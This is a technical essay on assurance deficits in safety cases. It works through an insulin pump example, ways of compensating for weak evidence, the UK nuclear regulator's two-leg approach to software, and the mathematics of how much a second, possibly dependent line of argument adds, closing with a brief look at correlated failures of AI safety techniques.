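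Two versions of the pump example show the difference between reducing an assurance deficit and accepting it. In the 2011 version, the developers worry that a word processor may have corrupted the design document. They have no reports of defects in it, and they argue that testing and analysis of the finished pump would reveal an error in the document. In the 2021 guidance, the concern is a commercial modelling tool. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group again cites the absence of reported problems, but it adds a manual inspection of the design models and an independent review of an inexperienced engineer's work. These are direct checks for errors, while the 2011 argument relies on catching their effects later.

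The University of York's guidance for autonomous systems, *Managing assurance deficits*, divides the responses differently. It still includes changes to the design and operation, but it combines the ways of gathering information into one response and adds accepting the risk. In the 2011 scheme, developers have to justify accepting any deficit that remains, so listing acceptance with the other responses could make it look like an easy alternative to them.

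The University of York also suggests that operators can relax restrictions as they learn more about the system in use. This lets them start with a small risk and collect evidence that no laboratory could provide, but the evidence comes from the restricted conditions. If a robot works behind a fence for a thousand days without incident, that shows very little about how it would behave among people, except where the same abilities matter in both places. Each time operators relax a restriction, they need a separate reason to think that the earlier experience still applies.

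Hawkins lists five options for addressing a challenge. Developers can rebut it, change the system or the risk argument, provide a confidence argument, provide an argument about operation, or plan to monitor for the problem. Some options depend on evidence that does not exist when the system goes into use. For example, to show that patients use the pump correctly, he cites training records and audit reports that staff can collect only later. He addresses the possibility that some hazards were missed partly through a process for reporting new ones.

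Monitoring after release is worthwhile because no earlier search will find every hazard. But it is a poor way to address an intolerable deficit, because the first report of a new hazard may come from a patient the pump has already injured. It works better where warning signs appear well before the harm, as when parts wear out faster than the developers predicted.

### Does confidence behave like risk?

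ALARP assumes that developers can spend money to make a system safer, as when they install a guard rail and fewer people fall. The benefit of spending money on confidence is less obvious, because more tests and a longer report do not in themselves change a medical pump or make patients safer.

Tests can still reduce risk if the developers act on the results. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a large program contains an infinite loop, and that control flow analysis finds 90% of such loops. If the developers run the analysis and correctly repair whatever it finds, the chance that they release a program with a loop falls to 0.5%. All of the benefit comes from the 4.5% of cases in which they find a loop and fix it. If the company would release the program whatever the analysis showed, the analysis would not benefit patients. A hardware backup that takes over when the program hangs would help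 whether or not anyone looked for the loop.

It makes sense to spend money on increasing confidence when the findings could change what people do. Someone proposing another month of tests should be able to say which results would lead to a redesign, a restriction or a delay. The rule about reasonable practicability does not require this, so developers could end up buying evidence mainly to reassure a regulator.

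However, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, give a reason not to treat confidence and risk as entirely separate. They argue that a proper assessment of risk needs a quantitative assessment of confidence in the claims behind it. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a protection system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. If the system would fail once in 10 demands in the remaining 1% of cases, the assessor should expect up to about 2 failures in 1,000 demands. If it would never work in those cases, the figure rises to about 11. The expected risk is more than five times higher, although the claim and the confidence in it are the same. A decision-maker who looked only at the claim would miss about half of the risk in the first case and about nine-tenths of it in the second.

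This also shows why it is hard to estimate how much harm a wrong belief could do. An engineer can estimate a guard rail's value from how many people fall and how badly they are hurt. Doing the same for an assurance deficit requires knowing how likely the assertion is to be false and how bad the consequences would be, and the deficit exists because that knowledge is missing. The estimate for the protection system depends heavily on what happens in the 1% of cases that the assessor understands least.

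Hawkins and Kelly rank claims by how much risk reduction they provide, which avoids having to put a value on confidence. Suppose that without any protection, 100 in 10,000 pump users would receive a dangerous overdose each year. A dose limiter reduces this by a factor of 100, and an alarm halves what is left, so the claimed rate is 0.5 in 10,000. The true rate would be 1 in 10,000 if the claim about the alarm were false, but 50 in 10,000 if the claim about the limiter were false. A doubt about the limiter therefore deserves far more effort than an equally likely doubt about the alarm.

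I think this works well for claims about protective features, and the 2011 advice on which assertions to cover first across a whole case uses the same idea. The approach is less helpful for something like the hazard list. The list does not reduce risk by itself, so it has no obvious place in the ranking, but a hazard missing from it gets no limiter or alarm. To rank a doubt about the list, the developers would have to estimate how dangerous the missing hazards are without knowing what they are.

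## Making up for a weak part of the argument with evidence from another

In the 2011 pump example, Hawkins and colleagues accept a design document that a word processor may have corrupted, partly because testing and analysis of the finished pump would reveal any such error. This is an example of compensation, but they explain the reasoning in only a sentence or two and leave several premises unstated.

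Suppose the designers meant to limit a single dose to 2.5 units of insulin, but the word processor dropped the decimal point, so the document now gives the limit as 25 units. Written out in full, the developers' reasoning would be something like this:

1. An error in the document that matters for safety concerns some feature of the pump, such as its dose limit.
2. The testers examined that feature on the pump as built.
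3. They compared the result with a source that the word processor could not have corrupted.
4. They would have noticed and reported any mismatch.
5. They reported none.
6. So the feature is as the designers intended, whatever the document now says.

The conclusion is about the pump, and the document could still be wrong. Whether the tests reveal the error depends on which figure the engineers built into the pump and which figure the testers expected to find:

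| Limit in the pump | Limit the testers expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 units | 2.5 units | The pump passes, and nobody notices the error in the document |
| 2.5 units | 25 units | The pump fails, and the investigation leads to the document |
| 25 units | 2.5 units | The pump fails, and the testers have found a dangerous fault |
| 25 units | 25 units | The pump passes, and it can deliver ten times the intended dose |

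The tests reveal the error in only two of the four cases. When both figures are 2.5, the dose limit is safe, but an analyst who used the document to decide how sensitive an alarm should be would have the wrong number. When both are 25, the tests give no protection. Hawkins and colleagues assume premise 3 when they describe the test results as "independent information about the design", but they do not say in their example where the testers got their expected results.

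Nuclear regulators address a similar problem in the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a common position of eleven organisations in nine countries. Software that supplies data to a safety system must belong to at least the same safety class as the system that processes the data, unless somebody checks the data independently by a different method or the developers show that the software cannot corrupt it. The task force also counts text editors among the tools that can affect whether software is correct, and it recommends inspecting a tool's output as one way to validate the tool. For the pump, this could mean comparing the released document with the designers' original figures, which takes little effort and would find the error in all four cases.

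### Conditions for valid compensation

The other evidence has to bear on the doubtful claim or on a claim that the doubtful claim supports. Excellent evidence that the pump will not give electric shocks cannot offset a gap in the evidence about hypoglycaemia, because preventing shocks does not protect a patient who receives too much insulin. If the developers are 80% sure that they have dealt with hypoglycaemia, they can be at most 80% sure that the pump is adequately safe, even if they are certain about every other hazard.

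The condition has to mean that the other evidence supports the higher claim without help from the doubtful claim. Otherwise the claim about electric shock would qualify as compensation, because it also supports the top claim. Tests of the dose limit meet the condition because they show that the pump limits doses whatever is written in the document. Insulation tests do not meet it, because the pump cannot be adequately safe unless the claim about hypoglycaemia is also true.

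If the regulator cares about total risk, developers can reasonably accept a little more risk from one hazard in exchange for less risk from another, provided they know both risks. An assurance deficit means that they don't know one of them. Suppose insulation tests show that the pump's risk of electric shock is far below its limit, by a margin of one death per 100,000 users per year. That margin would offset a rise in hypoglycaemia deaths from one to two per 100,000 users per year, but without the missing evidence the developers can't rule out a rise to fifty.

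The word-processor example also has a problem with relevance. The document describes the whole pump, so its errors could affect any of the five hazards. Tests of insulin delivery would not reveal a corrupted line in the list of materials, which could lead to an allergic reaction, or a wrong figure for the thickness of the insulation. The developers would have to trace every claim that relies on the document and find suitable evidence for each. "Testing and analysis of the pump" may well include all of this, but the phrase is too general for a reviewer to tell.

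The other evidence must also hold up if the deficit conceals a real error. To check this, developers can assume the worst plausible error is real and reread the compensating evidence with that in mind. If the document wrongly gives 25 units and the testers took their expected results from it, their passing tests can't reveal the error. A simulation built from the document would also miss it, however many thousands of doses it covered. This check needs no new data and is probably the most useful of the four, because such failures are easy to miss when the tests look just as thorough whether or not their expected results came from the corrupted document.

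Evidence can be relevant and unaffected by the weakness but still too weak to make up for it. According to *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, developers need about 46,000 tests without a failure to show with 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. By the same arithmetic, 4,600 such tests would show with 99% confidence that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, but they would give only about 37% confidence in the 1 in 10,000 claim, which is not nearly enough to fill a gap in the evidence for it.

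Finally, the compensating evidence must be evidence the developers haven't already counted. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the dose limit is faulty. A sound pump always passes their tests, and a faulty one passes one time in ten. When the pump passes, the chance of a fault falls to about 1.1%. If they then cite the same tests to compensate for the doubtful document, and treat this as a further reason to trust the dose limit, they might reduce the figure by the same factor again, to about 0.11%, even though they have learned nothing new.

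The grading scheme that Hawkins and Kelly proposed in 2009 allows this mistake, because the other evidence that makes a deficit look tolerable may already be the main support for the claim. Developers also grade each deficit separately, so they could use the same tests to excuse gaps in the design document, the code coverage and a supplier's records.

The same tests can be used three times without double counting, because one set of tests can address several different doubts. Suppose each gap has a 2% chance of hiding a fault, and the tests would reveal nine faults in ten. If the pump passes, each gap leaves a risk of about 0.2%, or 0.6% for all three. But if the testers later discover that their dose meter was broken, the tests no longer compensate for any of the gaps, and the total risk returns to about 6%. A list of which evidence compensates for which deficits would let developers see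 this immediately. Without it, they might correct the entry for the tests but leave in place three confidence arguments that no longer hold.

### Alternative and complementary support

Two premises give alternative support for a claim when either is enough on its own, and complementary support when the claim needs both. A software limit and a mechanical stop are alternatives if either can prevent an overdose. Evidence about the pump's three delivery modes is complementary, because the developers have to cover all three to show that the pump never delivers excess insulin. Even perfect evidence about priming doesn't show that a patient won't receive too much insulin overnight.

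Only alternative support allows direct compensation. If the developers lose confidence in the software limit, the mechanical stop can still support the claim, although how much it helps depends on whether the two could fail together. If they lose confidence in one of the delivery modes, they also lose confidence in the claim that depends on all three. They can then find other evidence about that mode, find evidence for the larger claim that doesn't rely on the division into modes, or claim less. For instance, a monitor that measures the total insulin leaving the pump and shuts the pump down at a limit would work in every mode. It would provide an alternative to the entire argument over delivery modes, so it could compensate for a gap in any of them.

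GSN diagrams do not clearly show whether branches are complementary or alternatives. The first diagram in the 2011 paper contains one strategy that argues over all hazards and another that argues over diverse evidence. It uses the same arrows for both, although the hazards are complementary and diverse evidence often offers alternatives. GSN has a symbol for alternatives, which Hawkins and colleagues use in their templates to let whoever fills in the template choose one or more branches. Because the symbol describes that choice, it would not show a reader of the finished argument which branches could stand alone. Developers who plan to rely on compensation should say so in the text of the strategy.

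Many real cases fall between the two kinds. Suppose the software tests ran 80% of the pump's code, and reviewers then inspected the remaining 20% line by line. The task force allows for this, noting that an item of evidence may not completely justify a claim and "other evidence items may fill the gaps". The inspection compensates for the poor test coverage, but the two items are complementary because neither covers all of the code. If the reviewers inspected an old version, there is again no valid evidence for the remaining 20%. A second set of tests that ran all of the code would have been an alternative, and the developers could then have lost either the first set or the inspection without much harm.

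The task force also warns that evidence collected in several different directions can fail to establish a property of the system because the pieces remain unrelated. It wants each piece to be logically related to a specific claim "rather than merely juxtaposed". A long list of favorable facts about the pump, such as an experienced team, a certified factory and low sales returns, can make a gap in the evidence seem less serious without supplying any of what is missing.

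### Two legs in British nuclear safety cases

ONR has a formal procedure for computer-based safety systems in nuclear facilities, such as software that shuts down a reactor, and the procedure includes compensation. Engineers can often estimate how reliable a valve is from how often similar valves have failed, but software is usually too complex for such methods. ONR therefore expects two lines of support, which it calls legs.

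The first leg, production excellence, concerns how the supplier made the system. It includes good design practice that follows current standards, a modern quality management system, and a testing programme that covers every function. The second, independent confidence building, is a thorough examination of the finished system by people independent of the supplier, who preferably use different methods. They analyse the product, check how the supplier designed and produced it, and assess the test programme.

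These legs determine how reliable the operator can claim the system is. If the justification isn't robust, ONR limits the claim to about three failures in 10 demands, a rate at which the system barely counts as a safety system. Even with a robust justification, ONR regards one failure in 10,000 demands as the best anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based system.

When the assessment of production finds weaknesses, ONR expects compensating activities aimed at those specific weaknesses, and the safety case has to justify why they are effective. For example, if a supplier kept no record of its code reviews, a new review of the code would meet the condition of relevance, but a longer test of the power supply would not.

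ONR also does not let operators count the same work twice. Compensating activities belong to the production leg and do not replace independent confidence building. An operator that has used a technique to compensate for a weakness in the production leg can use it again in the independent leg only in a suitably different form. ONR's example is static analysis, which examines code without running it. An operator could use one analysis tool to compensate for the weakness and a different one for the independent check. This gives reasonable protection if the tools miss different faults, though two tools can miss the same fault.

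The independent examiners normally check only the finished product, after the supplier has completed its own checks and any compensating activities. Otherwise, they might approve one version of the software while the supplier is still repairing another.

ONR does not let one leg replace the other, although the two resemble alternative support in that each is a reason to trust the same system. It may require less of one leg if the other is stronger, "but both legs need to be sound". Operators can therefore use strength in one leg to offset weakness in the other only if both meet a minimum standard. For example, an outstanding independent examination would not make up for a supplier's lack of a credible development process.

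Part of the reason is how ONR treats faults found by the independent leg. If the examiners find a significant number, the operator has to correct them, re-examine the production process for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system works. The faults are evidence about the process that produced the software, so they also bear on the parts where nobody has found a fault yet. Similarly, if testing the pump reveals that the word processor changed 2.5 to 25, the developers should correct the figure and then check every other number in the document.

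ONR is similarly cautious about combining weak systems. Suppose three low-integrity systems each fail in 3 of 10 demands. If their failures were independent, all three would fail together in only about 3 of 100. ONR tells inspectors to be wary of such calculations, because software systems can share a weakness that is hard to detect. In a given sequence of faults, the operator should claim no better than about 1 failure in 10 demands for the systems combined. If the operator claims more, inspectors should consider requiring it to treat each one as a full safety system.

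Issue 7 of the guide, published in December 2023, made no technical changes to the previous issue. ONR lists the next review for December 2026. ONR also belongs to the task force, whose 2026 revision has updated chapters on tools, pre-existing software, independent assessment and operating experience.

### When the development records are thin

A common problem is a component that works well but has poor development records. *Justification of an FPGA-Based System Performing a Category C Function* (Guerra and Sheridan, 2012) describes a safety justification that had to consider this. A British nuclear plant was replacing an obsolete system that detected vibration in its fuel assemblies. The new system used field programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic engineers can configure. The system's function was in the lowest safety category, but the only international standard for such chips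 in nuclear plants was written for the highest.

Guerra and Sheridan suggest that extensive field experience, with records of reported faults, could serve as an alternative way to show a device's quality when there is little evidence from its development. This satisfies the first condition, since both kinds of evidence bear on whether the device works. They are more cautious about searching a device for known types of vulnerability. A search that finds nothing can increase confidence, but it cannot be the only support for a claim of safety, because it is hard to argue that the search covered every type. The project was still under way, so they describe the approach but do not show how well the compensation worked.

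This approach also risks counting the same evidence twice. For systems in the lowest category, Guerra and Sheridan list data on prior use among the measures that might support the independent leg. If a developer has already used the same field records to replace missing development evidence, both legs depend on those records, and an error in them, such as users not reporting minor faults, would weaken both.

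The task force is more pessimistic about field experience. It finds that the records for existing software are often too poor to make up for missing knowledge about the product and its development. Even good records may come from a different version or different conditions, so the new application could run parts of the code that earlier users never reached. The task force therefore requires an explanation of how the earlier use differed and which version people used. It recommends recording the functions used, the range of inputs, the operating time and the date of the last severe error, among other details.

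### The value of limiting the worst case

The trade between confidence and consequences can be put into numbers. Bloomfield (2024), in *Using Assurance Cases for a Go/No Go Decision*, gives a formula for a system that has to work when called upon:

```
expected probability of failure on demand
    = target × confidence + worst case × (1 − confidence)
```

The target is the required probability of failure. Confidence is how sure the assessor is that the system meets the target, based on the evidence of production excellence. The worst case is an upper limit on the probability of failure if the system does not meet the target. The inputs below are invented for illustration.

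| | Target | Confidence | Worst case | Expected probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.000595 |
| More confidence | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.000199 |
| Better limit on the worst case | 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.000145 |

Initially, the 5% doubt contributes 0.0005 to the expected probability of failure per demand, about 84% of the total. The developers can reduce this contribution by gathering more evidence about production until they are 99% confident, which removes four-fifths of the doubt. Or they can leave the doubt at 5% and show that the system would fail no more than once in 1,000 demands even if they were wrong about the target. In this example, the second option reduces expected failures slightly more, although it doesn't make the developers more confident in their original claim.

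The second option is to leave the gap in the production evidence and compensate with other evidence that limits the harm the gap could do. For example, about 4,600 independent tests without a failure would support the limit of 1 in 1,000. The compensating evidence must hold even if the judgement about production is wrong, because the worst case in the formula matters only then. If the tests depend on the same faulty specification as the software, the limit fails in the 5% of cases it was meant to cover, and the expected probability of failure goes back to 0.000595.

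A small doubt about the limit itself matters less, as long as it has a different cause. Suppose the developers are 99% sure of the 0.001 limit, and the old limit of 0.01 applies if they are wrong. The expected figure then rises only from 0.000145 to about 0.00015.

None of the three results meets the target of 0.0001. With this formula, the expected figure is always worse than the target unless the assessor is certain or the worst case is no worse than the target. To get an expected figure of 0.0001, a regulator would have to require a stricter target. With 95% confidence and a worst case of 0.001, that target would be about 0.00005, which is stricter than ONR thinks anyone can currently justify for one computer-based system. The alternative is to add a different kind of system as a backup.

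The formula is deliberately simple and treats every case in which the assessor is wrong as the worst case, so it will usually overstate the risk. But the confidence figure comes from judgement, and a small change in it has a large effect on the result. Moving from 95% to 97% would cut the starting figure to about 0.0004 without any new test. Bloomfield warns against "positional bargaining" and against reducing the question to one dimension. Developers and assessors could easily spend a meeting arguing over those two percentage points when they should be asking what could be wrong with the production process.

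### What Assurance 2.0 still allows

Assurance 2.0 leaves much less room for compensation, because Bloomfield and Rushby treat the argument as an approximation to a deductive proof. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) sums up the standard for belief as a "practical indefeasibility criterion". Roughly, developers should examine the credible doubts thoroughly enough that they do not expect any that remain to overturn the conclusion. The paper also divides confidence into three perspectives: positive, negative and residual doubts.

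According to Bloomfield's slides, taking the positive perspective means checking whether the argument is sound, which requires valid logic and credible evidence and reasoning. The negative perspective is an active search for defeaters, and Bloomfield values their coverage, significance and diversity more than their number. Residual doubts are the gaps that remain, and developers have to assess the likelihood and consequences of each.

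One way he suggests to combine residual doubts is to add them, which gives a conservative total. If two steps carry doubts of 3% and 1%, the total is at most 4%. Better evidence for the second step could bring the total down to 3%, but no further, because strong evidence for one step doesn't reduce the doubt in another.

The pump's developers would still have several ways to use their tests under this standard:

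- They could record the possible corruption as a defeater and cite the tests as a reason to reject it. The tests would have to meet premise 3, and a reviewer could see whether they did.
- They could cite the tests and the document together as evidence for the same claim about the dose limit, and judge their combined weight.
- They could change the claim so that it concerns the pump as built, and no longer depends on the document.
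- They could accept the corruption as a residual doubt if it was unlikely and the consequences were small. A possible tenfold overdose would not qualify on consequences.

The first three are in effect compensation, because evidence from elsewhere deals with the weakness in the document. Developers could probably rewrite most compensation this way if it meets the four conditions. If they cannot, they may have been relying on a general impression that the rest of the case was strong, which is not valid compensation.

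However, the design document supports claims about all five hazards, so developers who rewrite the main argument might have to cite different tests in a dozen places to deal with one doubt about a word processor. A single confidence argument is easier to maintain, and a reviewer can read the whole response to the doubt in one place. For a broad deficit like this one, the 2011 approach seems more practical, provided the developers list the affected claims and the evidence for each. Changing the main argument is worthwhile for a single critical claim, such as the dose limit, because a reviewer who reads only that branch will still see what the claim depends on.

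Bloomfield and Rushby want principled ways to make cases easier and cheaper for systems that need less assurance. ONR's approach falls between theirs and that of Hawkins and colleagues. It allows explicit compensation, but only once both legs of the argument are sound.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) also applies Assurance 2.0, in this case to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Its example is a safety case about the misuse of a model for cyber attacks, and it treats the soundness of the argument separately from its residual risks. The researchers chose the method partly because it could support comparative judgements, which they think would help with deployment decisions even if nobody could calculate an absolute probability for the top claim. A comparative judgement is often enough to choose between ways to handle a deficit. In the example with the formula,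 a developer who doubts all of the inputs might still tell whether limiting the worst case would do more good than spending another month on the production records.

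## Finding weaknesses that several lines of argument share

Developers often support an important claim with several lines of argument, so that the claim still has support if one turns out to be unsound. This only works if the lines fail for different reasons. Hawkins and colleagues call shared deficits "common modes of failure in the argument", but they spend only one sentence on finding them, give no method, and leave this step out of their insulin pump example.

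Two cooling pumps that share a power supply both stop when it fails. Arguments can also fail together, even when the hardware they concern is completely separate. If a dose limiter and an alarm have separate circuits but engineers tested both with the same faulty meter, the test evidence for both is unreliable.

### What lines of argument can share

The most obvious shared weakness is an error in the specification. Suppose analysts prove that a program meets its specification, and testers check the program against results expected from the same specification. If the specification contains a wrong number and the programmers implemented it faithfully, the proof and the tests will both succeed. Two test campaigns can also share an oracle, which is the means of deciding whether a test passed. Hiring an outside laboratory for the second campaign does not help much if the laboratory uses the developers'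 pass/fail program.

An operating profile is an estimate of how often people will use a system in each way. A reliability test and a simulation that use the same profile will both miss a use that nobody expected. Two lines of argument can also share data, such as one set of patient records, or a tool, such as a simulator. They can share an assumption that appears in neither set of results, for instance that a patient never uses two pumps at once.

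Using the same team for both lines of argument is risky because people tend to repeat their own misreadings, but using different teams may not be enough. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes arguments in which separate teams of experts analyse the same evidence without communicating. This protects against one team misinterpreting the evidence, but if the evidence itself is corrupt, it will mislead both teams.

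### Two lines that each fail one time in ten

Suppose either of two lines of argument would be enough to support a claim, and each has a 10% chance of being unsound. The chance that both are unsound is 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% if they are independent, and 10% if they are always unsound together.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance of an error in the design document that would defeat both lines. This accounts for half of each line's 10%. In the other 95% of cases, each line can still fail for reasons of its own, which are independent of the other line's. If *u* is the chance of that, then:

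```
each line fails:   0.05 + 0.95u = 0.10,  so u = 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.0526

both lines fail:   0.05 + 0.95u² ≈ 0.05 + 0.0026 ≈ 0.053
```

Both lines now fail together in about 5.3% of cases, more than five times as often as if they were independent. Almost all of these failures come from the document. A third line with the same weakness would reduce the figure only to about 5.01%, and adding more such lines could never bring it below 5%.

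If the developers know nothing about the dependence, they can still set limits on the chance that both lines fail. It is at most 10%, because each line has only a 10% chance of failing, and it could be zero if the lines never fail together. The developers can therefore guarantee only 90% confidence. If the lines had confidence levels of 90% and 80%, the guarantee would still be 90%, because both lines can fail only when the stronger one does. The weaker line may be valuable, but the developers cannot claim any extra confidence for it until they learn something about the dependence.

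### A table of deficits against lines

Developers can look for shared deficits in five steps:

1. Trace each line down to the documents, data, tools, people and assumptions it depends on.
2. List the assurance deficits of each.
3. Make a table with a row for each deficit and a column for each line, and mark every line that the deficit could defeat.
4. Examine every row with more than one mark.
5. Ask what single discovery would defeat several lines, and add a row for anything new.

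The tracing is usually the hardest part, because a test report may depend on a document that it never mentions. *A Systematic Approach to Justifying Sufficient Confidence in Software Safety Arguments* (Ayoub et al., 2012) offers some help. It describes a method for constructing confidence arguments and identifying weaknesses, which uses a common characteristics map generalised from a safety case for a patient-controlled pain relief pump. The map shows the characteristics that recur in arguments about whether context and evidence are trustworthy, and how these relate to one another. Developers find the place on the map that matches an item in their argument, follow its connections, identify the other parts of the safety argument that are affected, and repeat the process for those parts.

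For the insulin pump, such a trace could lead from a test report to the test plan, then to the expected results, and then to the design document from which an engineer copied those results. Another trace could lead from a code analysis to the software specification and then to the same design document. The developers have to compare the traces to notice that both lead to that document, because the map is mainly for examining one item at a time.

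Suppose the claim is that the pump never delivers a dangerously large single dose. The developers have three lines of argument: bench tests that measure the doses, an analysis of the code against its specification, and the safety record of an earlier pump with the same dose limiter. Their table might look like this:

| Deficit | Bench tests | Code analysis | Earlier pump's record |
|---|---|---|---|
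| The design document may give the wrong dose limit | ● | ● | |
| The dose meter may read too low | ● | | |
| The analysis tool may miss some faults | | ● | |
| Patients may not report mild overdoses | | | ● |
| The new pump may contain a different software version | ● | ● | ● |
| The limit may be too high for children | ● | ● | ● |

The first row contains the word-processor error from the previous section. The bench tests miss it if the testers took their expected results from the specification, and the code analysis misses it because the code matches the specification. In that case, the two lines of argument agree only because both compare the software with the same faulty specification.

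The earlier pump's record has no mark in that row because patients who received ten times the intended dose would probably have become seriously ill, whatever the document said. The record is much less useful for detecting a limit that is slightly too high, since patients may not report mild symptoms.

Step 5 can add rows like the last one. To find such a weakness, someone has to ask what the developers could learn next month that would make all three lines of argument irrelevant. One answer is that doctors have begun prescribing the pump to children, while only adults used the earlier model. This weakness does not come from any fault in the tests or the analysis.

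Developers can still miss a shared deficit in a table if they describe it in two ways. "The test oracle may be wrong" and "the software specification may be wrong" would appear as separate rows with one mark each, but an error in the design document could make both true. For each row with one mark, the developers should ask what would have caused the problem. They also need to judge whether a shared deficit is likely enough to matter, because almost any two lines share something, even if it is only the office computer network. In the example with two lines that each fail 10% of the time, a shared deficit with a probability of one in a million would not matter, but one with a probability of 1% would, because it is as likely as both lines failing independently.

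### How much does a second line add?

Developers had used two lines of argument for years, including for the software that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B reactor, but they had no formal theory of how much the second one added. Bloomfield and Littlewood published an early version of such a theory in *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003), and their 2004 paper develops it through several examples.

Each line of argument, or leg, can be treated as a combination of evidence and assumptions that supports a claim with some level of confidence. In the previous section, about 4,600 tests without a failure gave 99% confidence, but only on the assumption that the tests represent real use. If engineers are only 99% sure of that assumption, and the claim is false whenever the assumption is, their doubt about the claim roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. Further testing can remove only the half that comes from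 the limited number of tests. A second leg is supposed to reduce the other half, which comes from doubt about the assumption.

Suppose each of two lines has a 10% chance of depending on a false assumption. Even with a true assumption, the evidence leaves a 10% chance that the claim is false. Confidence from one line is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. For two lines, Bloomfield and Littlewood use this upper limit on doubt:

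```
doubt = a(1 − r) + r
```

Here *a* is the 10% doubt that the evidence leaves, and *r* is the chance that both assumptions are false.

| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence from two lines |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (as if independent) | 89.1% |
| 0.5% | 89.55% |

If the assumptions always fail together, the second line adds no confidence. The formula gives two sound lines no more credit than one, so confidence cannot exceed 90%. At the other extreme, if two sound lines made the claim certain, independent assumptions would give 97.2%. Bloomfield and Littlewood derive the formula for assumptions that cannot both be true, which is impossible if each is 90% likely to be true. But the formula also follows from giving two sound lines no extra credit, so the figures in the table still hold.

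Combining different kinds of evidence can raise confidence. In one example, statistical tests alone give 81% confidence and a mathematical proof alone gives 90%. Together they give 98.1% if their assumptions are independent, but only 90%, the same as the proof alone, if the assumptions always fail together. Choosing two very different techniques therefore doesn't guarantee higher confidence.

Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that the assumptions behind different lines of argument are usually independent. If engineers discover that their tests did not represent real use, they misunderstood how people use the system. They should then be less sure that the specification for the proof captures the system's requirements correctly. General ignorance about the system can weaken both the testing and the proof, even if no single document contains an error.

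### When a second line lowers confidence

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007), Littlewood and Wright used a Bayesian network to examine where the dependence between lines of argument comes from. Their example is a system that should fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. One line of argument is testing, and the other is verification that the system meets its specification. The network has six variables: the system's true probability of failure, whether the specification is correct, whether the test oracle is correct, the test results, the verification result, and whether the assessor accepts the claim.

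The analysis covers only the best outcome, in which the system passes every test and the verification succeeds. It assumes, pessimistically, that verification always succeeds if the specification is wrong and that the testers never see a failure if the oracle is wrong. The assessor therefore has to decide how far to believe good results that a faulty system could also produce.

In one example, the specification has an 80% chance of being correct, the system passes 4,602 tests, and verification against a correct specification never makes a mistake. The remaining doubt about the claim is 0.022% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 9.8%, over 400 times as much, if the oracle is always wrong in that situation, even though the results are the same. The pump has a very similar problem, because a wrong design document makes both the specification and the expected test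 results wrong.

The most favourable result in the paper depends on a negative correlation between errors in the specification and errors in the oracle. Verification alone and testing alone each leave a doubt of 12%, and using both reduces it to 4.5%. The inputs for this example give only a 10% chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong, compared with 17.5% if the errors were independent. Littlewood and Wright report a positive covariance of 0.075, but their own table of probabilities makes it negative. Their formula gives a doubt of about 6.9% if the errors are independent, and about 9.1% if the covariance is positive, as reported. In another of their examples, which does have positive dependence, adding verification to testing reduces the doubt only from 7.4% to 6.2%.

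A second line can even do harm. This table gives the confidence in the claim for one set of inputs:

| | No verification | Successful verification |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 80.01% | 96.59% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.9627% | 96.71% |

Testing and verification each increase confidence when used alone. But if the assessor already has the test results, learning that verification succeeded increases doubt from about 0.04% to 3.3%.

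In this example, passing verification makes a wrong specification more likely, because a pass was unlikely if the specification was correct. Few systems are perfect, and verification against a correct specification almost never passes an imperfect one, while verification against a wrong specification always passes. After the tests, a pass is about 90 times as likely if the specification is wrong as if it is right, so it raises the chance of a wrong specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. A wrong specification usually comes with a wrong oracle, in which case the 10,006 passing tests are very weak evidence.

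Without the tests, verification is still useful because it rules out most of the unreliable systems behind the initial 20% doubt. Once the tests have ruled those systems out, verification mainly adds doubt about the specification. Test results can also raise doubt about the test oracle. In a separate example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because such a good record could plausibly mean that the oracle misses failures.

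These results are consistent with the rule that two lines guarantee at least as much confidence as the stronger one, because that rule requires the developers to judge each line after seeing all the evidence. Here, the verification result lowers confidence in the testing line itself, so the earlier figure of 99.96% no longer applies.

Littlewood and Wright admit that some of the inputs look unrealistic, especially the initial near certainty that the specification is correct. They do not claim that real experts would reach such a result, and their pessimistic assumptions probably make it easier to produce. They also found no case in which adding supportive tests to supportive verification reduced confidence. Still, an unexpectedly easy success is a good reason to check the specification.

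A more general finding is that no standard operation combines separate models of two lines of argument into a model of both. Someone has to work out what connects the two lines and add it to the combined model. This supports the decision by Hawkins and colleagues to address shared deficits in the overall confidence argument, because two people could each assess one line perfectly and still not know how much confidence the two together deserve.

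### Do AI safety techniques fail together?

Some AI developers plan to rely on defence in depth, which means using several safety techniques so that if one fails, the others still provide protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failure. All ten fail together in one in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if they are perfectly correlated.

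Dung and Mai ask which conditions could cause several techniques for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, to fail. They study failures of the techniques themselves, while an assurance deficit is a gap in what people know. But if a safety case relies on two techniques that fail in the same condition, and the developers do not know whether that condition holds, that gap is a shared assurance deficit.

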